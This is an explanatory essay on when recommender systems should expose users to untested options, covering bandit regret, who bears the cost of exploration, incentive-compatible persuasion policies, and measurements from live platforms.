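# When AI recommenders should expose users to untested options, and who bears the cost

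## Why someone has to try the untested option

A recommender suggests options to people and records how those options turn out. Netflix suggests films, Yelp suggests restaurants, Waze suggests routes, and a medical trial does something similar with treatments. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) points out that each user draws on what earlier users found and leaves behind a result that may help later users. This sharing works well only for options that people already choose, because a good dinner at one restaurant gives no information about the restaurant next door. An option that looks mediocre at the start may never be tried, and then nobody finds out whether the first impression was wrong.

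In research on this problem, *exploitation* means recommending the option that looks best on present knowledge, and *exploration* means recommending one that looks worse in order to learn about it. A *greedy* recommender always exploits. How good an option looks at the start depends on the *prior*, which is what people believe about the options before anyone has tried them, expressed as probabilities.

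*Regret* is the total value users lose compared with always getting the best option. If T users arrive and the two options are worth a and b, regret is T times the larger of a and b, minus the total value the users received. A user who is happy with a decent route still adds to regret if a faster one existed, even if they never learn of it.

### Two options and a hundred users

Slivkins (2021), in the textbook chapter *Exploration and Persuasion*, describes a situation in which users left to themselves fail to explore. For example, suppose there are two options. Option A is worth either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal odds, so its average is 0.5. Option B is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, so its average is 0.4. Each option's value is fixed and the same for everyone, so one try reveals it. Users know the odds but not the values. They arrive one at a time, choose once, and want the best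 result for themselves.

The first user takes A, since 0.5 is more than 0.4. Suppose the recommender uses *full disclosure*, meaning it shows every user all earlier results. If A proved to be worth 0.2, the second user tries B because it is better on average, and every later user knows both values. If A proved to be worth 0.8, the second user chooses that certain 0.8 over B's average of 0.4. That choice produces no new information, so every later user faces the same comparison and also takes A. Nobody ever tries B, although there is a 40 percent chance that it is the better option.

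With a hundred users, the four possible cases come out as follows.

| A is worth | B is worth | Probability | Choices under full disclosure | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | Everyone takes A | 20 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | Everyone takes A | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | The first user takes A, the rest take B | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | The first takes A, the second B, the rest A | 0.2 |

The probability-weighted average regret is 4.22, of which 4 comes from the top row. If the second user tried B in every case, the average would fall to 0.5 and stay there however many users arrived. Without that trial, the loss in the top row grows with each new user.

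The example needs only one explorer because its results don't vary. A real recommender may need a great many, since a good restaurant has bad evenings and one patient's recovery proves little about a drug. In the method that Slivkins analyses, the number of tries needed to tell two options apart can grow with the inverse square of the difference between them, so half the difference means roughly four times as many tries.

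### Who pays and who gains

If A has proved to be worth 0.8 and the second user tries B anyway, that user gets 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, an average loss of 0.4 compared with choosing A. If B is worth 1, every later user switches to it and gains 0.2, and if B is worthless, they choose A and lose nothing. Later users therefore gain an average of 0.08 each, so five of them are enough to offset the second user's loss. The 98 users who remain out of the hundred gain an average of 7.84 in total, but the second user receives none of it.

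*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes exploration in economic terms as an externality, a side effect that one party imposes on another. Here, future users impose it on the present user. This is unusual because the future users who benefit have not arrived yet and have asked for nothing, so the recommender acts on their behalf.

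The theory generally assumes a recommender that aims to raise the total welfare of its users. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, defend this assumption for the travel site TripAdvisor, arguing that it depends on advertising, so it needs visitors and attracts them by serving the average customer well. That is a generous view of a business, but it makes the problem clearer. Even without a greedy company or a selfish public, the conflict remains because total welfare can rise while one person's falls.

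The conflict can shrink or disappear when the same person makes the same choice repeatedly. A commuter who drives to the same office every day is the second user and also most of the later ones. If A is known to be worth 0.8, she gives up 0.4 once by trying B and gains 0.08 on each later trip, so with more than five later trips she has reason to try B without encouragement. How much repetition helps depends on how far ahead people look. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) models users who may explore within a short burst of activity but are mostly short-sighted over longer periods, so the same person returning for a new burst behaves much like a new person. Repetition also helps little with choices such as hotels, because few people book one in the same unfamiliar city six times.

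The other situation is when users do not know their place in the queue. Kremer and colleagues observe that if users think they are equally likely to be anywhere in line, they want what the recommender wants, which is the best result for the average user. In the example with a hundred users, the average user gets about 0.695 if the second user always tries B, and about 0.658 under full disclosure. A user who does not know her place should therefore prefer the exploration, but one who knows she is second should not. Real users usually have some idea of their place. Drivers, an example from the same paper, do not know their exact position but do know whether they set out before, during or after the rush hour.

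### Where the question came from

Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, dates the field to a 1933 paper by Thompson. The field's name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look alike but pay out differently. The original motivation was to design medical trials that would produce useful data while harming as few patients as possible.

The discomfort with exploration is also clearest in medicine, where it conflicts with a doctor's duty to treat the current patient as well as possible. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) describes this conflict, but adds that researchers learn more slowly if they feel obliged to take only the best-looking action for every patient, and that the missing knowledge can itself cause unfairness. Refusing to explore therefore harms people too, though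 they are harder to identify.

In the basic bandit problem, an algorithm picks the option. Users of a website pick for themselves and can ignore advice. Kremer and colleagues studied this difference in 2014. One of their cases was Waze, the navigation app, which needs drivers on every possible road in order to give good directions. Its president and co-founder had admitted that the app sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about it. Kremer and colleagues note that Waze must be careful how often it “sacrifices” drivers, or they will stop using it. They also use a numerical example to show how little users may explore when they see all the information. The first option is worth anything from −1 to 5 and the second anything from −5 to 5, with all values in each range equally likely. Fully informed users try the second option only if the first turns out to be worth 0 or less,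 which happens one time in six.

Che and Hörner's *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (2018; working paper 2013) studied the same difficulty for a newly released product. In their best design, the recommender over-recommends the product to a fraction of users, which they call spamming. It does so very little just after the release, then more often, and stops once the product looks bad enough. *Do you trust recommendations?* (2018), a Toulouse School of Economics (TSE) interview with Hörner, introduces the work as a search for designs that benefit users as a whole, although some people bear more of the burden than others.

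These two papers gave rise to research on *incentivized exploration*, which means getting self-interested users to explore by choosing what to tell them or by paying them. Researchers in this area mainly studied whether exploration could happen at all. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) asked who bears the burden, and said that systems that experiment on their users should, among other things, distribute risk fairly. They considered this urgent because large populations depend on some of these services, such as transport and healthcare.

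### Three yardsticks for a user's loss

Determining who carries the burden requires first knowing how large it is, which depends on what the user would otherwise have had. The literature uses several baselines for this, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same recommendation.

Suppose the recommender doesn't disclose the first user's result. If A turned out to be worth 0.2, it recommends B to the second user. If A turned out to be worth 0.8, it recommends A three times in four and B one time in four, to learn about B. If the second user follows the recommendation, that user gets 0.55 on average across all cases.

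The recommender can be compared with full disclosure. A second user who could see the first result would take A when it is worth 0.8 and B when A is worth 0.2, for an average of 0.6. The recommender leaves the second user 0.05 worse off than that on average. Later users often do better with the recommender than under full disclosure, because earlier users would have made different choices in the two cases. Suppose A is worth 0.8, and the second user tries B and reveals that it is worth 1. The fiftieth user then gets 1, whereas under full disclosure everyone would have chosen A and got 0.8.

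Another baseline is the *default option*, which the user would choose without a recommender. Without any earlier results, the second user would take A and get 0.5 on average. Compared with that, the recommender raises the user's average result by 0.05. Mansour and colleagues use this comparison when they describe their kind of exploration as a guarantee of fairness, because it does not lower anyone's expected result. A user can always ignore the advice and take whatever looked best at the start.

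The remaining measure compares the options using the data the recommender had when it made the recommendation. In one case out of eight, it sends the second user to B after recording that A is worth 0.8. Based on that data, B is worth 0.4 on average and A is certain to give 0.8, so the user's expected loss is 0.4. The other two measures average this case with more favorable ones, so they show a loss of only 0.05 or even a gain.

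The default option is the easiest of these standards to meet because it compares the user with somebody who knows nothing. That is a reason to be suspicious of it, since the recommender has relevant information and withholds it. *Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2019) sets a stricter standard. It also compares the user with one acting alone, but the system may never recommend an option that, given the recommender's information, is worse on average than what the user would get without it. In the example, this rule fully protects the second user, because the recommender may not send anybody to B once A has proved to be worth 0.8. But if B is actually worth 1, all hundred users miss the better option.

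## Deciding whether deliberate exploration is worth its cost

In the example with two options, a greedy recommender never tries B if A proves to be worth 0.8, which happens half the time. Slivkins proves that this kind of failure is general. If option values lie between 0 and 1 and one option has a higher prior average, the probability that a greedy recommender never tries the other is at least the difference between the two averages. This holds for any number of users, even when an option's results vary from one try to the next.

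The proof tracks the recommender's estimate of how much better A is than B. New results move the estimate up or down, but if the recommender updates rationally, the average over all possible outcomes equals the starting estimate. This also holds for the estimate taken just as the recommender first tries B, or after the last user if it never does. If it tries B, the estimate is zero or less, because a greedy recommender would otherwise have picked A. If it never tries B, the estimate is at most 1. The average can therefore equal the starting estimate only if the probability of never trying B is at least as large as that estimate.

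In the example, the starting difference is 0.1. After the first user, the estimate is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.2, which still averages 0.1. The theorem guarantees at least a 10 percent chance that nobody tries B, and the actual chance is 50 percent.

Never trying B does no damage if B is worse. Slivkins therefore adds the assumption that the two values are independent, so A's good results carry no information about B. In some fixed share of cases, B is then the better option and nobody finds out. Each additional user loses the same amount on average, so regret grows in proportion to the number of users. In the example, the loss is 0.04 per user, or 4 with a hundred users and 40 with a thousand. Slivkins's general formula puts the loss here at no less than about 0.002 per user, so it is a better guide to how regret grows than to how large it is. An algorithm that explores well can keep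 regret growing roughly with the square root of the number of users, so four times as many users only double it.

### How many later users it takes

As calculated earlier, once A is known to be worth 0.8, trying B is worthwhile if more than five users are still to come. More generally, let A be worth *a*, and let B be worth 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. The user who tries B loses *a* − *p* on average. Each later user gains *p*(1 − *a*) on average, the chance that B is better times the improvement. The trial is therefore worthwhile if the number of later users exceeds (*a* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *a*)).

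| Change to the example | Average cost of trying B | Average gain per later user | Fewest later users for which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.08 | 6 |
| A is worth 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 28 |
| B is good with probability 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 36 |
| Ten users try B before the first result arrives | 4.00 | 0.08 | 51 |
| B is worth −10 when it fails | 6.40 | 0.08 | 81 |

If every value in the example were ten times larger, the trial would still need six later users to justify it, because the loss and the gain would both grow tenfold. The number rises when a failure does much more harm than a success does good. If a failed B is worth −10, the 98 later users are still enough to justify the trial, but at −20 it would take 156. Under this calculation, small gains to many people can also justify severe harm to one person, which may be acceptable when recommending films but is much harder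 to accept when recommending drugs.

Reversibility matters because a recommender can withdraw a bad option only after feedback shows that the option is bad. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, describe this problem at the gaming platform Roblox, where a recommender chooses the thumbnail that advertises each game. The recommender often updates two to eight hours after a new thumbnail goes live, and until then it keeps showing the thumbnail based on its initial estimate.

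When results vary, the number of tries needed to tell which of two options is better grows with 1/*d*², where *d* is the difference between them. If the untested option is worse, each try loses *d*, so the total loss grows with 1/*d*. If it is better, each later user gains *d*. Making up the loss therefore takes a number of later users that grows with 1/*d*², so exploring for an improvement half as large requires about four times as many. A service with a few hundred users should look only for large differences.

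The number of later users who will benefit from exploration is a forecast. Counting everyone who will ever use the service nearly always gives too high a number, because news stories go stale, restaurants change cooks, and a user who gets a bad recommendation may leave for a rival.

### When varied users do the exploring

So far every user has valued the options identically. In practice people differ, and someone who already prefers B will try it without encouragement. Suppose one user in ten lives next door to restaurant B, and the short walk adds 0.5 to the value of a meal there. Even if A is worth 0.8, these neighbors expect 0.9 from B and go there. On average, the first neighbor is the tenth user to arrive. If B is worth 1, the users who went to A before then lose a little under 2 in total, compared with 20 if nobody ever tries B.

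Raghavan and colleagues study this effect in a model called the *linear contextual bandit*. Each option comes with a list of numbers describing it and the current user, such as price, distance and spiciness. The option's average value to that user is a weighted sum of those numbers. Nobody knows the weights at first, but they are the same for everyone, so a visit to one restaurant reveals something about the others, including those nobody has visited.

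The result requires the options' descriptions to vary enough. Formally, a small amount of random noise, drawn from a bell curve, must shift each number in every description independently. According to Raghavan and colleagues, Kannan and colleagues proved in 2018 that a greedy recommender's regret then grows no faster than about the square root of the number of users. Without this variation, no algorithm can guarantee slower growth in the worst case.

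Raghavan and colleagues get a stronger result from stronger assumptions. They assume that each round's descriptions are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, that there is some minimum uncertainty about the weights, and that data arrive in small batches. Under these conditions, the greedy recommender does almost as well as any algorithm could on the same problem, and its regret grows no faster than about the cube root of the number of users. For a million users, the cube root is 100 and the square root is 1,000, before constants and logarithmic factors. The harm that one group's data can do to another group also nearly disappears.

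Bastani and colleagues (2017) analyzed a harder case, in which each of two options has its own weights, so trying A reveals nothing about B. They needed a strong assumption about the mix of users, which implies that each option is best for some fixed share of them. They also assumed that few users are close to indifferent between the options. Under these assumptions, a greedy recommender's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of users.

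These conditions can fail in ordinary cases. If a new drug looks worse than the standard one for every patient, no patient has a selfish reason to take it. Many real features, such as whether a film has subtitles, don't vary by small random amounts. The neighbor's visit helps other diners only if the recommender can separate the quality of the meal from the convenience of the walk, which is easy in a model that assumes a weighted sum but may be impossible in practice. Kannan and colleagues also extended their result to options with separate weights, but only for a recommender that starts with a substantial amount of data, which somebody has to supply.

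Raghavan and colleagues note that greedy algorithms tend to work well in many applications. Before adding deliberate exploration, a designer can check the records for whether some users already choose each option for their own reasons. If they do, forcing others to try that option is probably a waste.

### Measurements from working recommenders

Companies usually test a change by applying it to one random group of users and comparing them with another. This works badly for exploration because when the recommender shows untested options to one group, it uses what it learns to serve both groups better. The comparison therefore includes the poor recommendations the first group received but misses much of the benefit.

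Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *PIE*, avoided this problem on the video service Facebook Watch by dividing users into four groups for four weeks. Two groups saw exploratory videos, about 6 percent of what they were shown, and the other two saw none. Within each pair, one group's recommender was trained on data that included exploration and the other's was not. The researchers removed some ordinary data from the training set with exploration so that both sets were the same size.

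Users who saw exploratory videos but did not benefit from the data had 0.53 percent less engagement than users who did neither. Users who benefited from the data without seeing exploratory videos had 0.28 percent more, and users who did both showed no significant change. These figures are the closest real equivalent to the example's loss of 0.4 for the explorer and gain of 0.08 for each later user. Taken at face value, two users who only benefit are enough to offset one who only explores. That ratio depends on how much data the explorers supply, so it would not hold if only a handful of users explored.

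Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, ran a different kind of test on one of the largest short-video platforms. They split the videos as well as the users, for instance giving 5 percent of users access to 5 percent of the videos, so that discoveries in one group could not help the other. One group's recommender reserved places for new and little-watched videos. A video stopped qualifying for these places once it had enough positive responses, and the researchers counted only the responses it received afterwards. Over three months, the exploring group had 48 percent more videos that reached 10,000 further positive responses and 54 percent more that reached 10 million, so exploration was finding major hits as well as niche videos.

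To test whether having more successful videos makes users happier, Su and colleagues hid a random share of videos from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell roughly in line with the reduction in videos that could find an audience, and the effect grew over time. They infer that adding such videos would increase the number of satisfied users, though they warn that the benefit may level off. This inference is the weakest step in their argument, because losing familiar content may hurt users more than gaining unfamiliar content helps them.

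Two of their other tests are more direct. In one, they trained separate models on data with and without exploration, then used both greedily. Users were more satisfied with the model that had learned from exploration, and its advantage grew for three months. In the other, which lasted six weeks, the number of satisfied daily users rose even in the group exposed to exploration. Su and colleagues suggest that people who watch short videos like fresh material and that the system helped them find new interests. Exploration may require little sacrifice from users who enjoy novelty for its own sake.

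*PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar long-term gain at the image-sharing site Pinterest. It compared users who saw only content from before the test with users who also saw newer content, after removing an equal amount of content from the second group's pool. It found that gains in retention outweighed the short-term losses from exploration, and that new content raised shopping sessions by 18.5 percent. However, this comparison measures the value of having new content at all. A greedy recommender would have found some of the same items, so only part of the gain comes from exploration.

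Claims that an early loss will turn into a later gain deserve some suspicion. For *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) gathered 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that such reversals are rare. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time. Changes to content quality are one exception. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it considered trashy, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but above the comparison group after three months. A platform that justifies exploration by its expected long-term gains should therefore run a long test. It should also keep each group's data separate, as the Facebook and short-video researchers did, because even a long test misses what other users gain if the groups share data.

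How much to explore is a separate decision, and the Roblox test suggests that a modest amount can be enough. For 20 days, Zhao and colleagues compared two new settings with the old system, which discarded all its data and started again whenever a developer added a picture. The new settings gave an added picture an initial 3 or 10 percent chance of beating the current favorite. Under both, the added picture eventually won about 72 percent of the time. Losing pictures received 64.1 percent of views under the old system, 52.1 percent under the 3 percent setting and 50.6 percent under the 10 percent setting. Roblox chose 10 percent, partly because it settled faster and partly because developers could barely see a 3 percent share on their dashboards and felt their pictures were getting too little exposure. Suppliers' preferences can therefore affect how much exploration users receive.

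### Exploration guided by language models

Recent systems try to reduce the losses from exploration by choosing better options to test. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one language model proposes new interests for users of a short-video platform and a second predicts which proposals people will like. The system generates five times as many proposals as before and keeps the most promising. An earlier attempt to train the proposing model directly on user reactions had failed because the model learned to repeat popular words such as "cat" and "toys". With two models, the recommendations were slightly less novel than the first model's alone, but users watched more of them. Users also watched more of them than of recommendations from the platform's ordinary systems for exploiting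 known interests.

*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to summarize each user's interests and suggest related new ones. In a live test of more than 30 days, watch time rose by 0.04 percent and active users by 0.03 percent. The test added familiar and new interests together, so it can't show how much of the increase came from exploration.

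In the same test, users were 13.6 percent more likely to watch a video they were shown if it came from a new interest rather than a familiar one. But the platform's ranking system had already filtered both kinds, and videos from the new interests got 41 percent fewer showings. Those that passed the filter may simply have been the ones users were most likely to watch, so the result doesn't establish that exploration has no downside.

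Better guesses greatly reduce the number of later users needed to break even. If a language model could pick options that are good 60 percent of the time instead of 40, trying one instead of an A worth 0.8 would lose the first user 0.2 on average and gain each later user 0.12, so two later users would be enough to make up the loss.

### When novelty stops helping

Exploration may also help the person who does it, up to a point. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, define exploration saturation as the level beyond which more exploration no longer improves a user's results. They looked for it in past MovieLens film ratings and Last.fm listening records, using four standard recommendation methods. Benefits often leveled off or became erratic as recommendations grew more varied, and with one method on the music data they fell steadily. Users with short histories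 reached saturation earlier.

The evidence is weak, though, because nobody in those records saw the recommendations. The main measure of success was whether a method's list contained the item the user later chose. A good film the user had never heard of would count as a failure. Ayiku and colleagues also place a user's limit at the first step where the measure fails to rise, and chance will often produce such a step when there is little data. Users with short histories have the least data, so chance may partly explain why they seem to saturate early.

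Live tests differ on which users respond most to exploration. In the 2026 test of written interest summaries, Wang and colleagues found that most of the improvement in satisfied watch time came from casual users. In the 2025 test with two language models, Wang and colleagues found that users who were more active took up more new interests. A platform has reason to set exploration levels separately for new and established users, but it should run tests to find the right levels.

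### Cheaper ways to learn the same thing

Sometimes the company's staff can test an option themselves, for example by driving a route or staying in a hotel, so no user has to explore unknowingly. In the example with A worth 0.8, a staff trial of B spares the second user the loss of 0.4 and lets that user share in the average gain of 0.08, so it is better than a user trial whenever it costs less than 0.48 in the same units. Staff trials work best for qualities that are the same for everyone, such as whether a road is open, and are less useful for matters of taste.

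Most substitutes are less reliable than a real trial, but they can still show which trials are worthwhile. Suppose a substitute gives the right answer about B 80 percent of the time. A favorable result raises the chance that B is good from 40 to 73 percent, and a single later user is then enough to justify a trial. An unfavorable result lowers the chance to 14 percent, and a trial is then justified only if there are more than 23 later users.

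At Pinterest, Gudmundsson and colleagues used merchants' past sales and better image analysis to predict which new items people would like. On one part of the site, improving the information used for ranking raised engagement with little-known content by 18.5 percent. A simple bonus for rarely shown items raised it by 3.1 percent, and a more advanced version added 5.3 percent. These figures add up gains from separate launches, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a platform should use what it can already learn about an option before testing it on people.

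Existing records are less useful if the recommender has always made the same choice in the same situation, because they contain no data on the alternative. Varying a few choices at random provides that data, at some cost. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulated benchmark for judging debt-collection policies from existing data, making 8 percent of decisions exploratory lowers the score by about half a percent, or $1.41 to $1.66 per decision. The score does not include how a badly chosen approach affects the borrower.

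Testing with simulated users costs even less. *Beyond Relevance* (2025) uses a language model to simulate each user and pick the more appealing of two recommendation lists, one with exploration and one without. This could identify a list that few people would want, but it can't show whether a new restaurant's food is good, because the model has only a description of the restaurant.

A simulator can also be out of date. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) examines when a real test is then worth running, using machines instead of people. Where nothing had changed, a planned test fell about 2 percent short of the benchmark policy's value, while two standard methods of continuous exploration fell short by 16 to 30 percent and 87 to 96 percent. Tests were worthwhile where conditions had changed and stayed changed, but had little advantage where the change reversed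 every 256 days. When mistakes cause large losses and there may be nothing new to find, a short test with a fixed end is safer than continuous exploration.

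## Getting users to explore by choosing what they are told

Even when a designer decides that some user must try the untested option, that user still has to agree. In the example with two options, a second user who hears that A proved to be worth 0.8 won't try B. But the user learns this only if the recommender reports it. Suppose it recommends B without reporting how A did. A may have turned out badly, or the recommender may be testing B. If A is likely enough to have turned out badly, it makes sense to follow the advice, even for a user who knows exactly how the recommender works.

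### Persuading one user

Economists call the one-user version of this problem *Bayesian persuasion*. Slivkins takes the technique from a 2011 paper of that name by Kamenica and Gentzkow. One party has information and decides how much of it to pass on. The other works out what the message implies and acts in their own interest. The informed party must fix its rule for what to pass on in advance, and the other party must know that rule. For example, a prosecutor chooses which evidence to seek before facing a judge, and a school chooses how to grade students whom employers will later assess.

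In the example, the recommender knows what A is worth by the time the second user arrives. Suppose its rule is to recommend B always when A is worth 0.2, and half the time when A is worth 0.8. To see how the second user should react, imagine the same situation in 200 cities. In 100 of them A is worth 0.2, and there every second user hears "B". In the other 100 A is worth 0.8, and there 50 second users hear "B" and 50 hear "A". For the 150 users who hear "B", the average value of A is

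(100 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.8) / 150 = 0.4.

B is also worth 0.4 on average, so these users have no reason to refuse it. If the recommender said "B" any more often when A was worth 0.8, A would be worth more than 0.4 on average to users who heard "B", and they would all choose A. Users who hear "A" know that it is worth 0.8.

Users therefore try B in 150 of the 200 cities, a probability of 0.75. Under full disclosure, the second user tries B only when A is worth 0.2, which has a probability of 0.5.

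Slivkins proves that no other messages could do better, and gives a general formula for cases where A has two possible values. If the higher value is *h*, and the averages of A and B are *a* and *b*, the highest achievable probability of a trial is (*h* − *a*) / (*h* − *b*). Here that is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. If B's average were 0.49 instead of 0.4, the probability would rise to 0.97, because a user who starts out nearly indifferent between A and B needs little persuading.

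If the recommender explores exactly half the time, a user who hears "B" is indifferent between A and B. Mansour and colleagues assume indifferent users follow the recommendation. Slivkins assumes they take A, so the recommender has to explore slightly less than half the time.

### What incentive compatibility requires

A recommendation is *incentive-compatible* if a user who knows the recommender's policy, but not its data, does best to follow it. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026) restates the standard condition. For user *t*, recommended option *s* and every other option *x*,

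E[value of *s* − value of *x* | *s*, the policy, *t*, earlier users complied] ≥ 0.

The left side is the average advantage of the recommended option, given everything listed after the bar. The user knows which option the recommender named, how the policy works and how many people came before, and assumes those people followed their recommendations. The user does not know what happened to them.

With two options, this condition is the same as requiring that users do at least as well on average as they would by taking A without advice. Mansour and colleagues point out that it is stricter with more options. A user who is told to take C might conclude that A had turned out badly and that B was a better replacement than C. That user would do better with C than with A but would still have a reason to ignore the recommendation.

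The recommender loses nothing by naming an option without giving reasons. If several longer messages would each lead the user to pick B, the recommender can replace them all with "B". The user would have preferred B after any of those messages, so B is still the better choice on average across them. Economists call this the revelation principle. It holds for users who reason perfectly about probabilities and trust the recommender to keep to its policy, though real users may want to see some evidence first.

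### What each user gets

The second user hears "B" with probability 0.75 and gets 0.4 on average, and hears "A" with probability 0.25 and gets 0.8. The overall average is 0.5, the same as a user would get from A without a recommender. Under full disclosure, the average would be 0.6.

The second user's average result matches the default option's because exploration uses up the whole benefit of the recommender's knowledge. Knowing what A is worth would raise the user's average result by 0.1, but the recommender sends the user to B a quarter of the time, at an average loss of 0.4, which lowers the average by the same 0.1. A recommender that explored less would leave the user some of the benefit.

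The third user is easier to persuade. By now the recommender often knows the value of both options, so "B" is more likely to be good advice. There are two situations in which it already knows that B is better:

- A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 1. This has probability 0.2, and the user gains 0.8 by following the advice.
- A is worth 0.8, the second user tried B, and it proved to be worth 1. This has probability 0.1, and the user gains 0.2.

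Together these contribute an average gain of 0.18. The only other case to explore is when A is worth 0.8 and the second user did not try B. It has probability 0.25 and an average loss of 0.4, so it contributes a loss of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. Since the gain is larger than the loss, the recommender can send the third user to B in every remaining case. It then has data on both options, and everyone from the fourth user on gets the better one.

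| User | No recommender | Full disclosure | Best incentive-compatible policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Each later user | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Total regret, 100 users | 20 | 4.22 | 0.52 |

Compared with full disclosure, the second and third users lose 0.18 between them, and the 97 who follow gain 0.04 each. A recommender that could force the second user to try B would reduce total regret to 0.50. Needing users' consent to each recommendation therefore adds only 0.02 to total regret, however many users arrive.

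### The best policy for a long line of users

Kremer and colleagues prove that the best policy follows the same pattern when the options' values are fixed but can lie anywhere in a range. The first user takes A. The second tries B if A's value falls below some threshold, the third tries B if the value lies between that threshold and a higher one, and so on. Each threshold is as high as it can be while the user is still willing to follow the recommendation. Once somebody has tried B, every later user gets the better option.

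The policy starts with low values of A because a user who tries B gives up little when A is only slightly better than B's average. This lets the recommender recommend B in more cases before the user would refuse. In the paper's numerical example, where A is worth anything from −1 to 5 and B averages 0, the recommender can send the second user to B whenever A is worth 1 or less, because A's average over those cases is also 0. This raises the chance that B is tried immediately from one in six to one in three.

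Kremer and colleagues also show that only a limited number of users ever explore, even if users keep arriving forever. After the second user, the remaining average losses from exploration total at most the difference between the options' prior averages. Each later user can absorb at least a minimum loss, because what the recommender has already learned makes its advice valuable. In the running example, the remaining loss is 0.10 and the third user could absorb 0.18, so one more explorer is enough. As the total loss is spread over more users, the average loss per user shrinks toward zero.

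If the line of users is finite, the earlier break-even calculation still applies, and the policy leaves B untested when too few users remain for their gains to offset the explorer's loss.

Users who know less about their place in line are easier to persuade. In Kremer and colleagues' rush-hour example, the best policy has only the first driver in each period explore. The less precisely drivers know their place, the closer the result comes to the ideal, but this also gives them a reason to try to find out their exact place.

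The problem is much harder with a longer list of options. Cohen and Mansour (2019), in *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, solved a version in which the option that looks best is worth −1, 0 or 1 and each of the others is worth −1 or 1. The difficult case is when the option that looked best turns out to be worth 0 and the others are worth less than 0 on average. Their best policy finishes testing the more promising options before it starts on the less promising ones. It randomly picks a different user for each option, and that user tests the option only if a test is still necessary.

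### Hiding a little exploration in a lot of good advice

These policies require each option to give the same result every time. When results vary, the recommender needs many tries of B, and the best policy becomes too difficult to work out exactly. Mansour and colleagues use a simpler method that mixes a few exploratory recommendations with many ordinary ones.

Their basic version first recommends A to a group of users and uses the results to decide which option looks better. It then divides later users into groups of size *L* and picks one person at random in each group to try B. Everyone else gets the option that looked better. A user who is told "B" may be the explorer, but the recommendation is also evidence in B's favor, because the whole group would have been told "B" if B had looked better. With large enough groups, this evidence outweighs the risk of being the explorer.

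Slivkins presents the same idea with a recommender that explores with probability ε at each recommendation. Let *G* be how much better B looks than A on the recommender's data, counted as zero when A looks better. Users will comply if ε is less than one third of the average of *G*. In the running example, B looks better by 0.2 half the time, so the average of *G* is 0.1. The recommender can therefore explore with a probability of just under 1 in 30.

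The true limit in the example is far higher. A user who follows a recommendation of B gains 0.1 on average from the cases where A is worth 0.2. A is worth 0.8 half the time, and the user then loses 0.4 with probability ε, which makes the average loss 0.2ε. The gain is at least as large as the loss when ε is at most 1 in 2.

Slivkins's condition is so conservative because it has to work for any pair of options and any purpose the recommender might have. The last step of the proof replaces several quantities with their largest possible values, and an earlier line would already permit 1 in 3. Mansour and colleagues derive a more precise condition for their groups, which requires *L* to be at least 1 plus the difference between the prior averages divided by the average of *G*. In the example that is 1 + 0.1 / 0.1, or groups of two, which matches the true limit.

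With groups of *L* users, collecting *k* tries of each option takes *kL* users plus an initial group the size of *k* or *L*, whichever is larger. Fifty tries of each option would take 150 users with groups of 2 and 1,600 with groups of 31. A designer who applied the simple condition without checking the exact one could expose users to months of unnecessary testing, or conclude that testing was impractical.

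The method also works for a long series of recommendations. The exploratory ones can come from any learning algorithm, including those that drop bad options early, and the ordinary ones use whatever exploration has revealed. A designer only needs to check the condition once, right after the initial group, because further data can't lower the average of *G*. More knowledge makes good advice more valuable, so users become more willing to accept an occasional test.

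This method slows learning. If the recommender explores in one recommendation out of ten, the learning algorithm gets only a tenth of the users, and the guaranteed limit on regret is about ten times the algorithm's own regret on those users, plus the regret from the initial group. Regret still grows only with the square root of the number of users, ignoring logarithmic factors. In a simpler method for variable results by Kremer and colleagues, it grows with the two-thirds power. For a million users, ignoring constants, regret would be about 10,000 with the simpler method and 1,000 with this one.

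The method works regardless of why the recommender wants users to try B. Mansour and colleagues mention a planner who wants to identify the worst options to ban them, and a vendor who prefers to sell expensive products. Both could use it. Incentive compatibility protects a user's average result, but it is not evidence that the recommender has good intentions. Whether withholding results in this way is deceptive is a separate question.

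### When persuasion is impossible

Some users will never try B, whatever the policy. Suppose A is worth either 0.45 or 0.55, and B still averages 0.4. No result for A could make B the better choice. The first user to hear "B" would know that nobody had tried it, so they would take A instead. The recommender would never learn anything about B, and the next user would be in the same position.

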